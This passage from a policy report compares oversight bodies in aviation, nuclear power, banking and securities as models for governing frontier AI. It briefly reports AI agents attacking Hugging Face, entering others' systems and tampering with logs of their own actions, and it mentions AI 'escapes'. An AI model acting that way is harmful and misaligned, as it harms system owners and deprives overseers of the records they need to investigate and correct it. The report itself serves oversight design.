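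After the MAX crashes, Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations because the accidents happened there. The NTSB took part, and in September 2019 it published recommendations to the FAA about the assumptions behind the MAX's safety assessment, including how pilots cope with several alarms at once. In 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX over Oregon because Boeing's workers had not refitted its bolts. The following year the NTSB named the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing as a contributing cause, a conclusion that an FAA department would have found much harder to write about its own agency.

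It is harder to prove that the NTSB's independence has made flying safer. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, but engines, training and air traffic control also improved, and nobody can know what the record would have been if the board had stayed inside the department. The House committee thinks the excellent record contributed to the complacency at Boeing and the FAA. An investigator also starts work only after the harm, so it can complement checks before release but not replace them.

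AI incidents would usually be harder to detect and reconstruct than the plane crashes the NTSB investigates. A crash is hard to miss, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders built to survive one. An AI agent can enter someone else's system unnoticed, the developer keeps the only full logs, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tampered with the record of their actions. AI investigators would need a law that requires developers to keep logs before anything goes wrong, in a form that neither the company nor its models can edit.

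## How have joint bodies worked in other industries?

Other industries have tried both sharing and dividing oversight. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, airlines and their regulator choose safety measures together, and stockbrokers fund the body that oversees them. Britain once managed financial crises through a committee of three public authorities. Only the aviation group is strictly a joint oversight body, because companies and officials make its decisions as equals, but the other three show how parts of the design work.

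### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants and enforces the law, while INPO presses its members to do better than the law requires.

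The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, describes INPO in a part that INPO wrote itself. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Dues from the 22 members supply most of its budget of about $110 million, which works out to roughly $5 million each. INPO's chief executive sits on the board with chief executives from the utilities, and a council of outsiders only advises.

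About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant, watches people at work and compares what it sees with written standards. The utility then gets a list of faults to correct and a numerical rating. The teams include engineers from other plants, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. Other engineers join INPO for 18 to 24 months, so borrowed staff make up about a third of its technical workforce. They know the industry's current practices and take good ideas back to their employers.

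INPO cannot fine a member or close a plant, so it relies heavily on pressure among chief executives. The executives must attend a meeting about its plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, whose company owned the Cook nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, said he was always clear about what was happening at Cook's two reactors but less clear about two of his coal-fired units.

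INPO also passes its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer, and the results affect what members pay. If a utility will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

These pressures work better when a regulator can also act. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. According to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The utility's board then took INPO's criticism much more seriously, and the company's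 leaders left.

INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants private. Members may not use its findings to gain a competitive advantage, and they are supposed to keep its documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly without these rules. That is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a poor rating predicts trouble.

American nuclear plants run well. According to INPO, the median plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its full output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. It is unclear how much of this is due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners earn more when their plants seldom break down. No group of American plants ran without INPO in the same years, so there is no comparison group.

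Even INPO's recent progress is hard to judge. It wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which can be forerunners of more serious ones, by 2030. INPO executive Jeff Place said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. In its own account for the NRC report, INPO calls the reduction "challenging" and describes a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024. Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but readers cannot tell without access to the members' data.

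INPO comes closest to a real joint body when it accredits the utilities' training programmes. The accrediting board has 16 to 24 members, who come from the nuclear industry, universities and training in other industries, or are nominated by the NRC. Each programme's accreditation comes up for renewal every six years, and a panel of five members, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, decides the case. The NRC checks each year that the process meets its training rule. An AI body could accredit evaluators in a similar way. Developers' engineers would help judge whether an evaluator is competent, but outsiders would have the majority, and the panel would not clear models for release.

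### Airlines and their regulator

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began in 1997. Its members include the FAA, NASA, Boeing, Airbus, airline associations and pilots' unions. It originally aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents on American airlines by 80 percent by 2007. Slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization list CAST's working rules, which include voluntary commitments and decisions by consensus.

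CAST began by studying past accidents. For crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, a joint team examined ten well-documented reports from several countries (AeroSafety World, 2007). The team wrote out the sequence of events in each crash and listed everything that somebody had done wrong or failed to do, including problems the official report had not spelled out. It then proposed remedies for each problem and rated how well each remedy would prevent such crashes. This gave the members a common basis for choosing among remedies, and airlines voluntarily adopted the ones they chose.

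The consensus rule worked partly because CAST's members mostly agree on the questions it handles. For example, Boeing and the pilots' unions both want fewer aircraft to crash into mountains. The FAA alone decides whether a new Boeing or Airbus model may fly, as it did with the 737 MAX, so Boeing does not vote on that in CAST.

Between 1998 and 2008, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent. The Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, cited this fall when it nominated CAST for an aviation award, according to NASA, and CAST won. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* instead credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Their effects are difficult to separate. In 2000, for example, the FAA issued a rule requiring equipment that warns pilots of rising ground, to prevent the same kind of crash that CAST's team had studied.

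CAST was also slow to measure its effect. *Aviation Safety*, a June 2000 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed Safer Skies, the FAA programme that included CAST's work. Only one of the programme's teams had developed a performance measure, and the FAA and the Department of Transportation had not agreed with the programme on how to measure progress towards the accident goal. GAO recorded that the FAA later tracked whether participants carried out their plans and how effective each safety measure was likely to be, but those predictions don't show whether the measures worked.

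General aviation, which covers most private flying, offers a rough comparison because it got a committee of officials and industry similar to CAST. Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* reports that the airlines' fatal accident rate fell by 74 percent under CAST, while the rate in general aviation did not improve significantly. A joint committee is evidently not enough by itself. CAST may still have helped, since an airline can retrain all its pilots after one decision, whereas a committee has to persuade private pilots one at a time.

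Chance also matters when accidents are this rare. An industry that averages two fatal accidents a year will have none in about 14 percent of years by chance. CAST probably helped, since its method was sound and its members could act on the results, but the 83 percent figure measures the safety of American flying in general rather than CAST's effect on it.

Sharing information is perhaps the part of CAST's work most relevant to AI. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA discussed safety problems twice a year in a protected setting called InfoShare, according to ICAO. Airline employees also report their own mistakes, partly because they are promised immunity from discipline for unintentional ones. But GAO found in 2010 that fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment kept some carriers, especially small ones, from taking part.

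### Shared data that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The danger had been visible in aviation safety data for years. NTSB chair Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, counts 4,067 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other. In 348 of these encounters, they came within 500 feet.

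The parties held different pieces of this evidence and defined it differently. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that there was no standard definition of a close encounter, that the Army's systems recorded no near misses in the area, and that the organisations had limited awareness of the data. *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* (Broderick) reports that an FAA risk tool flagged no near-collisions among more than 800 incidents over three years. A largely informal helicopter working group had suggested changes to the route where the collision happened, but nobody adopted them.

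FAA rules required one office to review the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce any record of these reviews for the Washington area. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for doing too little analysis and not acting in time. The earlier calculation assumed that someone who received all three warning signs would combine them, but nobody did in the Washington case. A shared database of AI incidents would therefore need a common definition of an escape and a named office required to read the reports and answer for its response.

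### Northern Rock and the committee of three

In 1997 Britain divided responsibility for its banks among three authorities. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England was responsible for the stability of the financial system, and the Treasury was responsible for the legal framework. A memorandum set out these duties, and the three met in a standing committee. No banks sat on the committee, so it is evidence about how regulators coordinate with each other, not about how they share power with companies.

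Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, and this funding dried up in August 2007. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, from a parliamentary inquiry, describes how a run on the bank began. At 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that the bank had asked for emergency support. The authorities settled the terms of the support in the early hours of Friday and announced them at 7 am. Long queues formed outside some branches that day, and the bank's website later collapsed. Britain's first bank run since Victorian times continued until the Treasury guaranteed the deposits on Monday.

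The Treasury Committee found a "significant failure" of the three-way arrangements and said they lacked a clear leadership structure. Each authority knew its ordinary duties, but nobody had the right to take charge when a crisis involved all three. The Independent reported that the MPs also blamed the FSA for "a substantial failure of regulation" in its own supervision of the bank. Giving the three authorities a leader would not have improved that supervision in the years before the crisis.

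Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, gave another explanation, blaming the interaction of four pieces of legislation, according to *King questioned over Northern Rock debacle*. Deposit insurance made matters worse because it covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. A customer with £20,000 stood to lose £1,800 and had good reason to join the queue. Even a perfectly run committee would have faced that incentive. But the authorities had had time to prepare. In The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*, the chairman of another parliamentary committee says the Treasury's lack of preparedness had been evident as early as 2004.

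The Treasury Committee advised against dismantling the arrangements, but Parliament eventually did. It first passed the Banking Act 2009, which made one body responsible for each step in dealing with a failing bank. The FSA decided whether a bank was failing, the Bank of England chose how to deal with it, for example by selling it, and the Treasury decided whether to nationalise it. The Financial Services Act 2012 then abolished the FSA. A new authority within the Bank of England took over supervising banks' soundness, and a separate Financial Conduct Authority oversaw how firms treat their customers.

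The 2012 Act kept several authorities but also settled which of them would decide in each foreseeable conflict. The Bank of England must warn the Treasury when public money may be at risk, and in a serious crisis the Treasury can then give the Bank orders. If the conduct authority plans something that could threaten financial stability, the supervisor of banks can order it not to.

In March 2023, the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank ran into trouble on a Friday. The Bank of England used its powers under the 2009 Act to sell the bank to HSBC by Monday morning, and depositors lost nothing. The case is encouraging but not conclusive, because the bank was much smaller than Northern Rock and had a willing buyer.

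### A watchdog that brokers pay for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers and is the model for the AI standards body that Hassabis proposed. Most firms that sell securities to the public must join. FINRA writes rules for them, examines them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The industry funds it, but governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties, so a public authority backs FINRA, as the NRC backs INPO.

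FINRA does punish large firms. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers, its largest penalty up to then. Its record with individual brokers is less reassuring. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru found that seven percent of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but other firms hired many of them.

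These figures fit the prediction that an industry's own organisation will enforce less than customers want, but they don't prove it, because nobody knows how many repeat offenders a government agency would have tolerated. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years despite repeated warnings. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that FINRA's staff had missed chances to investigate another large fraud, Allen Stanford's. FINRA has one advantage over INPO in that it publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. The economists used these records, and nobody could do a similar study of INPO's ratings.

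Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's examinations, unlike tests of frontier AI, have never produced national security assets. The law may also limit how far an AI body could copy FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body cannot use such power without government supervision. A private AI body that refused to clear a model might face the same objection. If a public official had to review each refusal before it took effect, the official would need enough staff to do so within days.

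### Ways to coordinate without a joint vote

Separate authorities can get many of the benefits of a joint body by coordinating while each keeps its own legal powers. Legislatures often give several agencies power over the same problem, and merging the agencies afterwards is difficult and may not help. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, two American legal scholars, therefore describe the main tools for coordination in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012).

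The simplest tool is a duty to consult, which can be weak or strong. Suppose a state regulator is about to clear an AI model and the federal testing centre thinks the model could help someone build a weapon. If the regulator only has to ask for the centre's view, it can clear the model without addressing the warning. If it also has to answer publicly, it must explain why it disagrees, and the explanation will be on record if the warning proves right. If it needs the centre's agreement, the centre can block the release, and the two offices share responsibility for the result. The duty to answer seems best for most decisions, because it makes the regulator address the warning and leaves one office in charge.

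Agencies can also sign a memorandum of understanding, in which they agree who does what and which information they will share. A memorandum is quick to write and easy to revise, but courts usually cannot enforce it. The NRC has this kind of agreement with INPO, although INPO is a private body. The NRC gets operating data that INPO collects, and its staff can watch some INPO inspections if the members concerned agree. Britain's 1997 memorandum was less successful because it did not settle who would lead in a crisis. A memorandum between AI authorities should name the office that leads the response when an AI agent is already attacking someone, and the offices should rehearse that response together.

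The strongest tool is a joint rule, which two agencies write together and each issues under its own statute. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued joint rules on cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy, so that a manufacturer could design one fleet to satisfy both. A joint rule takes longer to write than a memorandum, but it binds companies and a court can review it. For AI, a joint rule would suit the isolation of test networks, because one set of technical requirements could serve both a safety regulator and a cybersecurity agency. Each agency would still answer for enforcing its part.

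### What AI developers share with airlines and nuclear operators

INPO and CAST have the best records of the four, though nobody knows how much of the improvement they caused. In both, the members want to avoid any accident, an outside authority can force them to act, and people can report problems without disclosing them to competitors or the press. The table compares all four bodies and frontier AI on these conditions.

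| Condition | INPO | CAST | Britain's committee of three | FINRA | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members suffer from one another's accidents | Yes, strongly | Yes | Partly, as each authority had its own duties | Weakly | Partly |
| An outsider can force them to act | Yes, the NRC | Yes, the FAA for airlines and manufacturers | Only through ministers and Parliament | Yes, the SEC | In the EU, but hardly in the US |
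| People can report problems in confidence | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes, among the three | Partly | Only in places |

Place told Gallier that a significant event at any nuclear plant creates problems for the whole industry. In 2026, the attack on Hugging Face similarly contributed to demands for regulation that would bind all AI developers. But a developer can also win customers when a rival has an accident. American utilities mostly served separate territories when they founded INPO, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers.

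The companies now designing new reactors are a better guide to how AI developers might behave than the established utilities are. They compete for investors and customers, and they are more reluctant to share information. Place attributes this to their concern for intellectual property, and INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them. A joint AI body should expect the same difficulty, especially if it wants to borrow engineers from one developer to inspect another.

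A legislature could strengthen the shared interest. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from one American reactor accident exceeds its operator's insurance, every reactor operator has to help pay the rest. Suppose six AI developers were under a similar rule and one caused $4 billion of damage. If it paid the first $1 billion itself and all six split the remaining $3 billion equally, it would owe $1.5 billion and each of the others $500 million. The other five would therefore want to know how it tests its agents. The developer at fault has to pay substantially more than the others, or it would have less reason to be careful, which is the problem Holmstrom found in teams.

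The United States largely lacks an outside enforcer for frontier AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues think an agreement among developers could come before a law, as it did in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York banks' clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the clearing house to settle its payments. An AI developer can sell its models without belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, so an agreement among developers would need some other penalty, such as loss of insurance or government contracts.

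A regulator also has to use its enforcement powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 even though the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had been worried about the bank for years. After the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the plant's managers had less reason to doubt that the regulator would act.

Confidential reporting is the easiest of the three conditions to create, but the Super Intelligence Force is not well suited to receive the reports, because one of its leaders also heads the Federal Trade Commission, an enforcement agency. In aviation, NASA collects reports of mistakes and near misses, removes the names, and leaves enforcement to the FAA, because pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. A reporting system for AI could likewise send reports of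 near misses to an office without the power to punish. The protection should not cover concealment or deliberate violations, and developers would still have to notify the regulator and the victims when an AI agent got into someone else's systems.
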